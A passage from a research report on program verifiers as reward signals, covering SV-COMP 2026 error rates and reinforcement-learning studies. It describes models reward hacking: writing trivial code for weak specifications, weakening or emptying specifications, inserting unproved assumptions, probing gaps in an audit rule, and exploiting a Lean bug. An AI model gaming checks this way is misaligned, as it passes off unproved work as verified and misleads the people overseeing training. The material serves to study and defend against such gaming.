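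| Category and tool | Solved | Unconfirmed | Wrong proofs | False alarms | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C overall** (11,835 violating, 24,567 correct) | | | | | |
| UAutomizer | 16,550 | 736 | 3 (0.03%) | 7 (0.03%) | 19,106 (52%) |
| CPAchecker | 21,632 | 930 | 0 | 4 (0.02%) | 13,836 (38%) |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 | 347 | 3 (0.03%) | 2 (0.01%) | 19,892 (55%) |
| **C reachability** (3,067 violating, 11,308 correct) | | | | | |
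| CPAchecker | 8,053 | 365 | 0 | 2 (0.02%) | 5,955 (41%) |
| ESBMC-kind | 7,273 | 2,456 | 0 | 0 | 4,646 (32%) |
| Symbiotic | 4,080 | 207 | 0 | 1 (0.01%) | 10,087 (70%) |
| **C concurrency** (604 violating, 2,520 correct) | | | | | |
| Deagle | 2,513 | 19 | 3 (0.5%) | 1 (0.04%) | 588 (19%) |
| Dartagnan | 2,052 | 43 | 1 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) | 1,025 (33%) |
| iekke | 2,473 | 216 | 22 (3.6%) | 44 (1.7%) | 369 (12%) |
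| **Java** (719 violating, 1,012 correct) | | | | | |
| JBMC | 1,033 | 315 | 13 (1.8%) | 1 (0.1%) | 369 (21%) |
| GDart | 920 | 107 | 1 (0.1%) | 1 (0.1%) | 702 (41%) |
| JLiSA | 617 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,113 (64%) |

In the other four parts of C overall, the medalists produced four false alarms and two wrong proofs between them. Both wrong proofs came from Symbiotic in memory safety. The share of tasks the medalists left unanswered ranged from 7% for Symbiotic in memory safety to 71% for Symbiotic on "software systems", which include Linux device drivers and command-line utilities.

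The percentage of wrong proofs estimates *a*, the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong program, but it can fall just because a tool answers less often. Dividing the wrong proofs by a count of the tool's verdicts avoids this. UAutomizer's 3 wrong proofs are 0.03% of its 11,856 "correct" verdicts and 0.06% of the 5,436 violating programs on which it reached a verdict. Both figures are very low, as is its percentage of wrong proofs. JBMC's published totals don't separate "correct" verdicts from reports of violations, but the category has only 1,012 correct programs, so at least 1.3% of JBMC's "correct" verdicts were wrong.

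Medals are a poor guide to choosing a verifier to use as a reward. The newcomer iekke won bronze in concurrency despite 22 wrong proofs and 44 false alarms, because it solved many more tasks than most of its rivals. JBMC won gold in Java with 13 wrong proofs, ahead of JLiSA, which had no wrong proofs but solved far fewer tasks. A developer who is more concerned about wrong proofs than missing answers would prefer JLiSA.

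The scoring also explains why UAutomizer won the overall C category even though CPAchecker solved 5,082 more tasks and had fewer errors. A combined category gives equal weight to each of its parts, however many tasks they contain. In one reachability group, Hardness, CPAchecker solved about 4,300 tasks and UAutomizer solved fewer than 400. That group has 6,789 tasks but counts for a fourteenth of the reachability score, which is a sixth of the overall score.

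All the programs in Hardness are correct, so no tool can produce a wrong proof there, and nearly half of the reachability tasks therefore provide no evidence about *a*. In the other reachability groups, CPAchecker produced no wrong proofs on 3,067 violating programs. If those were a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.1%. But the sample isn't random. Across all C tasks, 42% of the violating programs come from Juliet, a collection of small programs that demonstrate known kinds of fault. CPAchecker got full marks on all 3,271 of Juliet's memory-safety tasks, but these programs resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of varied programs would.

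Missing answers are a much larger problem than wrong ones for anyone who wants to prove programs correct. If unconfirmed verdicts are counted as right, UAutomizer proved 48% of the correct C programs, CPAchecker 59% and Symbiotic 37%. These are estimates, for unannotated code, of *t*, the chance that a verifier accepts a correct program. An AI agent could raise *t* by adding invariants or rewriting its code, which no one does during the competition.

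### Tools with negative scores

Several verifiers lost far more points than they gained. Many of these are older tools that no team supported in 2026, which the organisers still run but don't rank. One of these older tools, Meta's bug finder Infer, scored −104,028 on SV-COMP's Hardness tasks. All 6,789 programs in those tasks are correct, so Infer must have raised at least 6,502 false alarms.

Other verifiers produced many wrong proofs. COASTAL, an unsupported Java tool, scored −11,526 on the assertion tasks. Even if it raised a false alarm on all 300 correct programs, that score means it also declared at least 211 of the 686 faulty ones correct. By the same reasoning, the C verifier DIVINE wrongly proved correct at least 160 of 658 faulty programs derived from Intel's TDX Module, which is security software.

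Verifiers with active teams can also score far below zero. CSeq had a team in 2026 and scored −12,677 in concurrency. On the overflow tasks in that category, it must have raised false alarms on at least 243 of the 660 correct programs. SVF-SVC, which also had a team, scored −9,866 in reachability.

A verifier can also get a good total score despite making many errors. Nacpa, which combines existing verification components, scored −40,158 in the Hardness group, and a score that low requires at least 2,510 false alarms. Its total reachability score was still 5,959, higher than those of several established tools, because Hardness is only one of 14 equally weighted groups.

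CBMC, the checker that PyVeritas uses for its translated programs, scored very differently depending on the kind of verdict counted. It scored 13,998 in a category that counts only "correct" verdicts and −2,932 in one that counts only reported violations, where it lost more points for false alarms than it gained for finding real violations. No team supported CBMC in 2026. As a training filter, such a tool would waste correct programs by rejecting them, but it could still be safer than one that produces many wrong proofs.

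### Changes since 2025

The number of C tasks grew from 33,353 to 36,402 between the two years. *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025) reports the earlier results.

| Tool and category | Wrong proofs, 2025 → 2026 | False alarms, 2025 → 2026 | Share solved, 2025 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer, C overall | 8 → 3 | 0 → 7 | 50% → 45% |
| CPAchecker, C overall | 1 → 0 | 6 → 4 | 61% → 59% |
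| Deagle, concurrency | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 79% → 80% |
| Dartagnan, concurrency | 3 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 63% → 66% |
| JBMC, Java | 0 → 13 | 0 → 1 | 64% → 60% |

The leading C verifiers produced slightly fewer wrong proofs, though the numbers are too small to establish a trend. ESBMC-kind, the version of ESBMC that uses *k*-induction, improved more clearly: its wrong verdicts in reachability fell from 14 to none. But most of the tasks were already public in 2025, so its developers could have fixed the specific faults these tasks had exposed.

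A clean record on one set of tasks does not guarantee a clean record on the next, as JBMC's results in the Java category show. The 2025 Java score counted 673 assertion tasks, while the 2026 edition had 986 assertion tasks and another 745 about runtime exceptions. On assertions alone, JBMC's score fell from 628 to 283, even though the maximum rose from 926 to 1,286. Scores also fell for three Java tools that had no team in either year, COASTAL (−3,960 to −11,526), JDart (−1,224 to −5,776) and SPF (184 to −748). GDart and SWAT improved, as did Java-Ranger, which had lost its team.

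### Witnesses and validators

A right verdict may earn no points unless the verifier also produces a witness for it. The witness for a "correct" verdict typically contains loop invariants, like the one in the `Find` example, while the witness for a violation describes how a run reaches the fault. Programs called validators then try to confirm the witness, and one confirmation is enough. A validator has 5 minutes of CPU time for a correctness witness and 90 seconds for a violation witness.

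This rule can withhold points from verdicts that are right. Validators failed to confirm 2,456 of ESBMC-kind's right answers in reachability, a quarter of the total. The rule also raises the break-even probability for a "correct" verdict. If validators confirm three quarters of the "correct" verdicts that a tool gets right, giving one raises the tool's expected score only when it is more than 95.5% likely to be right, because a wrong proof loses 32 points even if no validator confirms it.

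The witnesses in Philipp's system list every step of a solver's argument, so a small program can check them. SV-COMP's witnesses usually contain only hints, so the validator must reconstruct much of the proof, which takes a tool about as complex as the verifier. UAutomizer, CPAchecker, Goblint and Mopsa all compete as both verifiers and validators, so a validator from the same project may confirm a verifier's result.

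For many tasks, the rules require no confirmed witness for a "correct" verdict. According to Beyer and Strejček, there is no supported format for correctness witnesses for reachability tasks with arrays, floating-point numbers or heap memory, or for any tasks on memory safety, memory cleanup or data races. Java runtime exceptions have no supported format either. Validators examine witnesses for termination, the remaining concurrent C programs and Java assertions on a trial basis, without affecting the score. These exceptions cover 31% of the correct C programs (7,514 of 24,567) and all the correct Java programs.

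The medalists' wrong proofs in memory safety, concurrency and Java all fall within these exceptions. The medalists had no wrong proofs in overflow, reachability and software systems, where most or all "correct" verdicts need a confirmed witness. This doesn't show that the requirement prevents wrong proofs, because concurrent programs are hard to analyse anyway and the termination medalists had no wrong proofs even without it.

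The better evidence for witnesses is that the leading validators rarely confirmed a bad one. In the validation results of SV-COMP (2026), validators should have rejected 15,654 correctness witnesses for C programs. UAutomizer wrongly confirmed 11 of them, CPAchecker 2 and Goblint none. A pipeline that accepted only programs with a confirmed witness would probably stop most wrong proofs of this kind, but it would also reject correct programs whose witnesses no validator could confirm. Its builders would have to choose the validator carefully. Mopsa had no wrong proofs as a verifier but scored −15,899 as a validator of correctness witnesses, and LIV scored −65,595.

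These figures depend partly on voting. The right answer for a witness is known in advance if somebody wrote the witness by hand, or if the verifier's verdict on the program was wrong. For every other witness, the organisers take a vote among the validators that reached a decision. There must be at least two votes and at least 75% must agree, so a vote among two or three validators has to be unanimous.

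A witness doesn't count if the validators' vote on it fails, which happened to 30,448 correctness witnesses, or 22% of the total. When the vote succeeds, a mistake that most validators share becomes the official answer, and a validator that correctly disagrees loses points. Beyer and Strejček acknowledge that the counts of validator errors are therefore not completely objective.

The expected verdicts on the programs come from the contributors who supply the tasks, not from voting. Participants can challenge these verdicts after seeing the results. The organisers excluded 121 C tasks and 47 Java tasks in 2026, typically because somebody had changed them late. The leading C verifiers make so few errors that a handful of wrong expected verdicts could noticeably change their error rates.

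### What carries over to AI-written code

The error rates in the table come from programs that the developers had already seen. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* links to a public repository of all the tasks. Before the final evaluation, teams go through a training phase in which they submit their tools, receive the results, repair faults and submit again. In 2026, the organisers carried out 7.5 million verification runs in this phase, about seven times as many as in the final evaluation. They froze the tasks only about two weeks before the phase ended. The wrong proofs in the table therefore remained after teams had spent months repairing their tools against largely the same programs.

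In *Demonstrating ARG-V's Generation of Realistic Java Benchmarks for SV-COMP*, Moloney, Dyer and Sherman (2026) tested four leading Java verifiers from 2025 on unfamiliar code. Their tool, ARG-V, collected code from public GitHub projects, removed outside dependencies and prepared it for verification. They added assertions by hand, avoiding recursion and complicated data structures. This produced 68 programs averaging 41.7 lines, almost the same as the existing Java tasks. Some were checked for both Java properties, giving 98 tasks, of which 28 contained a violation.

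The share of tasks without a definite verdict rose from 26% on the existing tasks to 53% on the new ones. For Java-Ranger it rose from 32% to 88%. Both sets had a two-minute time limit, so the limit doesn't explain the difference.

Wrong proofs also became more common for two of the four tools. The share of "correct" verdicts that were right fell from 100% to 95% for JBMC and from 98% to 74% for MLB. The published rates imply that JBMC wrongly declared 2 of the 28 violating tasks correct and MLB 6, while GDart and Java-Ranger made no such errors. JBMC also raised about 11 false alarms on the 70 correct tasks.

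JBMC's 7% rate is very uncertain because there were so few violating tasks, but the practical difference could be large. If 40% of a model's programs are wrong, then by the selection formula about 0.04% of accepted programs would be wrong at UAutomizer's competition rates, and about 8% at JBMC's rates on the new programs.

Moloney and colleagues suggest that the verifiers may be overfitted to the public tasks, but they couldn't determine why the new programs were harder. They ruled out length, floating-point arithmetic and the use of Java's standard library as explanations. The organisers have since added 70 ARG-V tasks to the competition, so developers can now use those to fix their tools too.

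Moloney's follow-up thesis, *Leveraging Code Embeddings to Identify and Address Blind Spots in Benchmark Creation*, suggests that one likely cause is that the public tasks omit much of everyday Java. Moloney notes that many tasks come from the verifiers' own regression tests, which developers write for features their tools already support. To find different programs, Moloney used a language model to turn code into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then picked candidates far from the existing tasks. The resulting 86 tasks were harder for each of the four best Java verifiers from 2026.

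| Feature | Share of the new programs | Share of existing SV-COMP Java files |
|---|---|---|
| Generic types | 74% | 0.4% |
| Collections | 49% | 2.5% |
| Maps (Java's dictionaries) | 47% | 0.9% |
| Recursion | 77% | 5.6% |
| Lambda functions | 7% | 0% |

Moloney chose these programs because they were unusual, so the verifiers' results on them can't be used to estimate performance on typical code. But maps and collections are ordinary features, and a language model would use them often. A verifier can have an excellent record on the existing tasks without having been tested on much code that uses these features.

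The C tasks include more industrial code, and verifiers usually give no answer on it. On the 836 tasks from Intel's TDX Module, CPAchecker had the best score, 71 out of a possible 1,014, and most tools solved none of the tasks. Deagle, the concurrency winner, scored −11 out of a possible 123 on 66 selected tasks that Huawei sponsored. A gate that rejects code when the verifier gives no answer would let very little of this code through, and a training reward would give the model almost nothing to learn from.

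Treating the medalists as typical would also be too optimistic. They are the top three of up to several dozen tools, and their error rates are measured on the same tasks used to rank them, so part of a medalist's low error count may be luck that would not recur on other programs. A verifier chosen for its medal will probably have a somewhat higher error rate on new code, even without overfitting.

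Combining several medalists may add less safety than expected because many of them share components. Beyer and Strejček list 20 solvers and frameworks that at least two tools use, and nearly 60 of the evaluated tools rely on one or more of them. All three overflow medals went to tools built on the Ultimate framework, so a fault in Ultimate could cause errors in all three.

Even a rate of wrong proofs measured on fresh, realistic code would come from programs that nobody wrote to get past a verifier. People contributed the SV-COMP tasks to test or demonstrate something, and most of the faulty programs contain ordinary mistakes. CPAchecker gave no wrong proofs for the 11,835 C programs that contain violations, yet fuzzing had earlier exposed four defects in it that cause wrong proofs. A clean competition record therefore doesn't rule out defects that a model could learn to trigger. The organisers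 publish the logs of every run in *Results of the 15th Intl. Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026), so researchers can at least examine each known wrong proof and check whether a model's programs resemble the one that was wrongly proved.

The competition also did not include Dafny, Verus or Nagini, the tools that developers most often use to reward models for verified code. They rely on annotations, whereas SV-COMP tests fully automatic tools, mostly on general properties such as the absence of overflow. Its results provide little information about weak specifications or unproved assumptions, because contributors set the program and the property in advance.

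The competition has no Python category. It covers only C, Java and SV-LIB, a new format with the kind of precise formal definition that Beyer and Strejček say is "painfully missing" for C and Java. ESBMC and Mopsa analyse both Python and C, but their scores cover only C. In the shared-counter example from ESBMC's manual, the tool misses the fault only in the Python version, so ESBMC could score perfectly on the C tasks and still have this problem.

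## Training language models on the verdicts of program verifiers

In reinforcement learning, unlike in SV-COMP, the programs come from a model that is rewarded for obtaining a "verified" verdict. Four projects published since July 2025 trained models on Dafny's verdicts, and one of them also used Nagini. The projects document shortcuts involving weak or altered specifications and unproved assumptions.

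### Rewarding proved programs

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. The tasks were Dafny versions of exercises from a collection called APPS, taken from the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues. Each task has an English description, a specification, sometimes a few helper functions, and a method with an empty body that the model must fill in. The reward has three levels:

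| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Program compiles, verifies and passes a cheating check | 1.0 |
| Program compiles and passes the cheating check, but does not verify | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The cheating check compares the program's pre- and postconditions with the original ones, ignoring spacing. It also searches for two constructs that let a program pass without a proof.

The model made eight attempts at a time on each of 618 training tasks, which took about 200,000 Dafny runs. On 265 other tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 and ended at 0.539. Tan describes this as a rise in verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, but a program that compiles and fails verification still earns 0.1, so the share of verified programs at the peak was between 53% and 58%.

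Tan then read the model's answers to five test tasks, which the training software had logged at every checkpoint. The answers had become short, and they barely changed between checkpoints. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition only required the result to be at least zero, so the model wrote code that returned zero. In a task about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's code called that function.

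Dafny's verdict was right for both programs, but only the cowbell program is wrong code. The farm program returns the correct area, but rewarding it harms the training, because the model earned full reward without working out the calculation. Tan also found that the model had drifted towards standard templates that compile, which earn a reward of 0.1 even when the proof fails.

Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the 58.1% came from flawed specifications. But they show that comparing the specification with the original is not enough, because the original may already be too weak.

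### Results after removing flawed tasks

For the next run, Tan started with all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5, another language model, scored each task on how well the specification matched the English description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how difficult the task was. Tan kept the 1,149 tasks with acceptable scores, including 196 of the 677 from APPS. Some of the others were only rejected for being easy, so these numbers don't measure how common weak specifications are.

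| Run | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 7B model, average reward | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered tasks, 7B model, average reward | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| Filtered tasks, 30B model with up to four attempts, share verified | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The 7B model did much worse on the filtered tasks, perhaps because flawed specifications had inflated the first result. But the new tasks were also harder, came from more sources and required a different output format.

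The reward on the training tasks fell too, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting does not explain the decline after the peak. Tan's explanation is that the model got too little to learn from. The training method compares attempts at the same task, so a task teaches nothing if every attempt gets the same reward. If each of *K* attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of a mixture of successes and failures is:

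```
1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K
```

If a model passes a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that eight attempts include both a pass and a failure is 99% when *p* is 0.5 but only 8% when *p* is 0.01. Flawed tasks can therefore have a disproportionate influence on training, because a weak model almost always fails a well-specified hard task but sometimes passes a badly specified one, and it learns from those occasional passes.

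In the last run, a larger model received Dafny's error messages after each failure and could try up to four times. The reward for success on attempt *t* was 0.75 to the power *t* − 1, with a penalty of 0.5 for changing the specification. The model's verified pass rate was 5.4% before training and 31.1% after. The thesis's abstract gives the starting rate as 9.7%, but that figure is the smaller model's average reward, which includes credit for compiling.

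The larger model seldom used the error messages. The first attempt failed in 558 logged training episodes, and only 14 of these ended in a verified program. In more than half of the 558, the model resorted to empty or nearly empty edits.

### When the model also writes the specification

Tan's models exploited weak specifications that came with the tasks. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) gave models finished Dafny code and trained them to write its specification. This makes the problem worse, because the model can choose a specification that any program would satisfy.

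When rewarded only for output that compiled and verified, the models learned to drop specification clauses that Dafny could not prove and to add empty ones, such as a statement that a number equals itself. For a method that finds a princess in a grid, one model wrote a specification stating only that the returned coordinates would be at least −1 and less than the grid's size, which allows almost any answer.

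Yan and colleagues then added what they call a subset reward, which compares the model's specification with a reference. Dafny has to prove two claims:

```
reference precondition ⇒ model's precondition
reference precondition ⇒ (model's postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)
```

The first claim prevents the model from excluding inputs that the reference allows. The second requires the model to give a guarantee at least as strong as the reference's.

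| Model size | Reward | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Compiling and verifying | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5B | With subset reward | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14B | Compiling and verifying | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14B | With subset reward | 85.9% | 55.3% |

The reward with the higher verification rate produced weaker specifications at all five model sizes. A developer who tracked only the share of verified programs would have chosen the worse model. Even with the subset reward, Dafny verified about 31% of the 14B model's outputs without proving that their specifications matched the reference. Some of these specifications may be strong enough, since Dafny can fail to prove a true implication.

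The reference specifications can also be too weak, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them and the team filtered them with Dafny, which cannot detect this flaw. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that searches a list for a name. The reference requires that a match exist if the method reports one, but sets no condition for when the method reports none. A model trained with a reward like the subset reward added a condition for the first list element only. The resulting specification was already stronger than the reference, so strengthening it further would not have increased the reward.

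Their alternative is to run the code on chosen inputs, replace each output with a wrong one, and check how many of the wrong outputs the specification rules out. For a method that returns the largest element of a list, one test pairs the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 with the result 100. A specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element allows 100. Adding a requirement that the result be in the list rules it out.

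Half of the maximum reward in *SpecRL* depends on the share of impossible results rejected, and only programs that verify can earn any of it. In an experiment with a 1.5B model, removing this part of the reward cut the share rejected from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing both the reward for verification and the requirement to verify raised the share to 29.4%, but fewer programs verified than before reinforcement learning because the model had learned to write strong claims that Dafny could not prove.

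Despite the gains, the best 7B model rejected only 24.3% of the impossible results on the main test set. The tests also treat the code's behaviour as correct, so a specification that exactly describes buggy behaviour gets a full score.

### Partial credit for partial proofs

Ma and colleagues keep the specification fixed and have the model write the code and its proof. They give credit for the obligations a program satisfies, which addresses the shortage of successes that held back Tan's filtered run. The model works as an agent for up to 20 turns. It can run the verifier, read the errors and submit improved versions, and its best submission counts.

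Before an episode begins, the system counts the proof obligations that the task leaves open in each of five categories. For category *c*, let *N* be that count and *e* the number of failures the verifier reports for a submission. The obligation ratio Ω is a weighted average of the shares proved:

```
r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c
Ω   = (sum of w_c × r_c) / (sum of w_c),  over categories with N_c > 0
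```

When the model has to write the code, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety checks 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25. Suppose a task has four postconditions and two safety checks, and a program fails one postcondition. Then the ratio Ω is (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5, or about 0.83. The counts are fixed in advance, so the model cannot raise the ratio by adding trivial invariants.

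An audit then makes two checks. The specification check compares the submitted specification with the original, and the proof check looks for unproved assumptions and other ways of skipping a proof. Each expression in brackets below is 1 if true and 0 if false:

```
score = Ω − 1 × (specification changed) − 3 × (proof check failed)
          + 2 × (verified, and both checks passed)
```

For the example task, the possible submissions rank as follows. The two dishonest programs get the highest Ω they could have.

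| Submission | Ω | Penalty | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof, original specification | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Verifies after weakening the specification | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| No submission at all | – | – | – | −1.5 |
| Verifies with an unproved assumption | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |

A reward based only on the verifier's verdict would give full marks to the complete proof and to both dishonest programs. In one published episode, the model submitted an empty program, which Dafny reported as verified because there was nothing to prove. The audit found that the specification was missing, and the submission scored −0.6. On the next turn, the model restored the original text, added the missing invariant and scored 3.

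Partial credit can still rank unfinished programs wrongly. In another published episode, the task was to find two numbers in an unsorted list that add up to a target. The model's first program used a method that works only for sorted lists, but it scored 1. Its third program used a correct method but lacked loop invariants, and on its own it scored 0.67. Dafny reported that it could not prove the first program's invariants, which were false, but it assumed them when it checked the postconditions, so the postconditions passed. The ratio ignores failures in invariants that the model added.

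Ma and colleagues took care to avoid a similar effect in a separate task, where the model receives correct code and only has to write the annotations. They also checked whether these annotations were strong enough to prove the steps of a hidden reference proof. They inserted each step as a separate assertion, because a step inserted as a loop invariant would help to prove itself. When they tried inserting the steps as invariants, even programs with meaningless annotations passed most of these checks.

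### How much the models improved

The main experiments used a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. A second model, trained to write annotations and then frozen, rewrote the annotations of each submission, and the better of the original and rewritten versions counted. The table shows the share of test tasks on which the model's code and proof passed both the verifier and the audit.

| Test set | Verifier | Before training | After training |
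|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Dafny | 66.1% | 93.5% |
| SWE-Proof | Nagini | 56.3% | 100% |
| HumanEval-Dafny | Dafny | 67.9% | 92.4% |
| HumanEval-Nagini | Nagini | 40.7% | 54.4% |
| HumanEval-Verus | Verus | 17.2% | 36.6% |

The models trained only on other tasks from DafnyBench and SWE-Proof, so the HumanEval rows measure how far the skill transfers. When otherwise identical training gave a reward of 1 for an audited proof and 0 for anything else, the DafnyBench result was 71.0%, so partial credit accounts for most of the improvement. Without the second model's help, the results were 88.7% on DafnyBench and 87.5% on SWE-Proof.

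The trained model's perfect score on SWE-Proof is less impressive than it looks, because Claude Opus 4.7 reached 97.3% without this training, and the reference programs for 243 of the benchmark's 500 tasks need no proof annotations. The same trained model failed almost half the tasks in HumanEval-Nagini, a benchmark of ordinary single functions.

All the results come from the checkpoint that did best on the test tasks, which makes them somewhat too high. The number of test tasks is also unclear. The paper reports 109 for SWE-Proof, but no whole number of successes out of 109 gives 56.3% or 87.5%. Both percentages would fit 32 tasks. With 32 tasks, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

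A fixed specification can still be a poor one. Tan's filter kept only 294 of 443 tasks from DafnyBench, though it removed easy tasks as well as flawed ones. Ma and colleagues describe no comparable filter for weak specifications, so some of the 93.5% may be programs that satisfy their specifications without doing much.

### A proof beside a patch

Proving a SWE-Proof program correct does not change the Python project that the program models. In a further experiment, the agent had to submit both the proved program and a patch for the project. The patch was checked against the project's own tests, which the agent never saw, to determine whether it resolved the issue. The reward for the patch was the share of failing tests it made pass, minus the share of passing tests it broke, plus 3 if it made every failing test pass and broke no passing ones.

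During training, the share of the 109 test issues resolved rose from 59.6% to a peak of 72.5%, and the share of episodes with a fully verified Nagini program rose from 76.1% to a peak of 88.1%. The two peaks came at different checkpoints. At the last checkpoint, 95 programs verified and 79 issues were resolved, so in at least 16 cases the agent verified its Nagini program but did not resolve the issue.

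The gap was wider without the second model to help with annotations. By the last checkpoint, the verification rate had risen from 84.4% to 89.9%, while the share of resolved issues had barely moved, from 62.4% to 63.3%. At that checkpoint, at least 29 issues had a verified program but an unsuccessful patch.

These cases could arise even if Nagini was right about every program it accepted, because nothing in the experiment proves that the patch behaves like the Nagini program. For Python projects, a reward based on such a proof therefore needs a separate check on the code that people will run. In this experiment the tests provided that check, though tests can miss bugs.

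### What the audit can detect

Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on the model's size, often because the model had rewritten a specification it was supposed to leave unchanged. After training, the 35B model's rate fell to almost zero on DafnyBench and to 0.4% on SWE-Proof code generation. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model stops trying these shortcuts once they no longer earn reward. That is plausible, but the rate would also fall if the model had switched to shortcuts that the audit doesn't detect.

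One logged episode shows how such a switch might begin. The task, taken from DafnyBench, was impossible because for some allowed inputs no whole number had the required properties. The model worked this out and used an unproved assumption to complete the proof. Dafny reported every obligation as proved. The audit found the assumption and a method missing from the program, so the score was −3.

On the next turn, the model considered whether the rule covered only the wording it had used and might allow another form of assumption. It drafted a version with different wording but reached the length limit before submitting anything. The episode shows that a model can respond to a rejection by looking for gaps in the rule, at least when no honest solution exists. It doesn't show that training taught the model to do this, because the test came after only 20 training steps.

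The specification check would be hard to get around in this way. It compares the specification with a reference and rejects any change in content, including kinds of change that nobody anticipated. The proof check has no such reference, because a program can have many valid proofs. It searches for a list of constructs that let a program skip a proof, and it misses any that aren't on the list. The list has to be complete for each language, and a new version of the language may introduce more of these constructs. The check also permits constructs that the task's author wrote, so if the original file contains a false axiom, every solution can use it.

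Neither check would catch a defect in the verifier. Both examine the program text, and a program that exploits a defect can keep the original specification and contain no assumptions. It would then pass the audit, receive the bonus and score 3, the same as a correct program. Philipp's three known bugs in Verus are defects of this kind, and the gaps in Nagini's model of Python could have the same effect.

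Partial credit might even help a model find a defect in the verifier. The ratio is based on the failures that the verifier reports, so a defect that hides a single failed obligation raises the score even if the program as a whole still fails. Ma and colleagues dealt with a harmless version of this problem. A program that doesn't compile produces no failed obligations and would get a ratio of 1, so they set its ratio to 0.

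### Whether any model has learned to use a verifier defect

None of these four projects shows a model learning to exploit a true soundness defect in a program verifier, but none reports looking for one by checking the accepted programs with a second verifier. Yan and colleagues write that Dafny's solver "will never erroneously accept an invalid one", and Ma and colleagues describe program verifiers as sound. Neither statement can be relied on as a general rule, because testers have found bugs in Dafny and Z3.

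*Re:Form* includes a list of postconditions that it calls trivially true, but one clause in the list requires the sum of two numbers to differ from itself, which is impossible. If Dafny accepted that program, its proof was wrong. The paper doesn't show the verifier's output for the program, so it is more likely that the clause is a misprint or that Dafny rejected the program.

The closest documented case involves the proof assistant Lean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in versions before 4.20.0 that let a proof-search command report success even though Lean's kernel had not checked the theorem in the normal way. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. One was for a problem in the miniF2F collection and two for problems in PutnamBench.

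Three proofs don't establish that such models will find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward, though the paper treats them as evidence of this. To show that training caused the behaviour, researchers would have to find that the model used the faulty command more often as training went on, or more often than a similar model without the reward. In addition, Lean is not an automated program verifier, and the bug was in the software around its kernel. Still, a trained model produced false successes through a real defect, and they ended up among its published results.

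The same thing may not have happened yet with Dafny or Nagini because a model will usually learn to use weak specifications and assumptions first, and because the training runs were short. If one program in a million triggered a defect, a run with 200,000 verifier calls, like Tan's first one, would have an 18% chance of meeting it at least once. If the rate were one in 10,000, the model would meet it about 20 times, which might be enough to reinforce the habit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty training rewards, likewise concludes that a repeatable error becomes exploitable only if the model can reach whatever triggers it.

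Better audits remove the easier shortcuts but leave the reward for a wrong proof unchanged, so exploiting a verifier defect becomes relatively more rewarding. Models are also more likely to find a defect if they are more capable or train for longer. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing a reward checker with large numbers of generated inputs before training starts. Developers can also look for wrong proofs after training. Ma and colleagues, who used Dafny 4.11.0 and Nagini 1.2.0, recorded the text and verdict of every submission. Anyone with those records could run the accepted programs on many inputs, or recheck them with a later version of the verifier, to see whether any violate their specifications.

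## Training experiments in which the checker's errors are known

When a model trains on Dafny's verdicts, nobody knows how many of the accepted programs violate their specifications. Several research teams have therefore used simpler tasks, in which a computer can determine the right verdict on every answer. They reward a model with a flawed checker and score the same answers with an exact checker, whose scores they don't use for training. The difference between the two scores shows how much reward the model got from the flawed checker's mistakes.

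### Access rules with a complete list of reasons

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of access rules that allow or block an AI agent's requests. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. This gives 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a computer to find every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, but would no longer settle it if any feature were removed from the set.

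The model has to explain a decision by naming the features behind it. The exact reward combines precision *P*, the share of named features that matter, with recall *R*, the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation covers:

```
reward = 2PR / (P + R),  minus penalties for length or a wrong decision
```

Suppose three features settle a decision and the model names eight, including those three. Then *P* is 3/8, *R* is 1 and the exact reward is about 0.55. One of the flawed checkers tests only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision, so it gives this answer the full reward despite the five unnecessary features.

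The team compared seven kinds of flawed checker. Before training, it audited most of them on pairs of explanations with known scores. It counted how often each checker preferred the worse explanation, with a tie counting as half an error. It then trained a model with about 4 billion parameters for 150 steps with each checker. Every run started from a true score of 0.73. Where a table cell has two figures, they come from two separate runs.

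| Checker used as reward | Wrong preferences in the audit | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Named features are enough | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Recall without precision | 13% | 0.69 |
| Decision only, reasons ignored | 50% | 0.71 |
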